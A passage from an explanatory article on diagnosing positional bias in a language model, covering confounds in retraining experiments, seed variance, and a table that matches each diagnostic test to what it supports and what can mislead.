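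But the balanced set also contains more stories that reveal the culprit early. The model may have improved because it had more practice with clues like stained gloves and unguarded thoughts, not because position became less useful. Moving the reveals within the same training stories would avoid this problem but make some plots incoherent. The retrained copy is also a different model from the one the website uses, so its results show only that the data can produce the preference. The moving test shows that the website's model has it.

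A fair comparison needs several training runs. In a milder version of their test, Xu and Gao filled the empty fields with one generic sentence instead of text about the task. The losses varied widely between copies of the model that differed only in random seed, so a single pair of runs could have been misleading in either direction.

### Matching tests to claims

| Test | What a positive result supports | What can mislead |
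|---|---|---|
| Count positions and fit a position-only baseline | The dataset has a positional regularity | A weak baseline can miss positions relative to landmarks or document types |
| Score each position separately | The model makes more errors at some positions | Facts at those positions may be harder to recognise |
| Move the fact or the cue | The model's answers depend on position | The edited text may be incoherent |
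| Remove the fact | The model gives confident answers without the fact | Other hints may remain, or the model may never have learned to answer "none" |
| Check calibration by the position the model picked | Users can't trust the stated confidence at some positions | A calibrated model may still use only position |
| Add or cut neutral text | The model relies on one kind of position more than another | The added text may not be neutral |
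| Train a probe | The model's internal states contain position information | The probe may have memorised the task, and the model may not use the information |
| Erase or change position information inside the model | The model uses position information | The change may damage grammar or be unfamiliar to the model |
| Retrain on a changed distribution | The training data produced the preference | The new data may differ in content as well as position |
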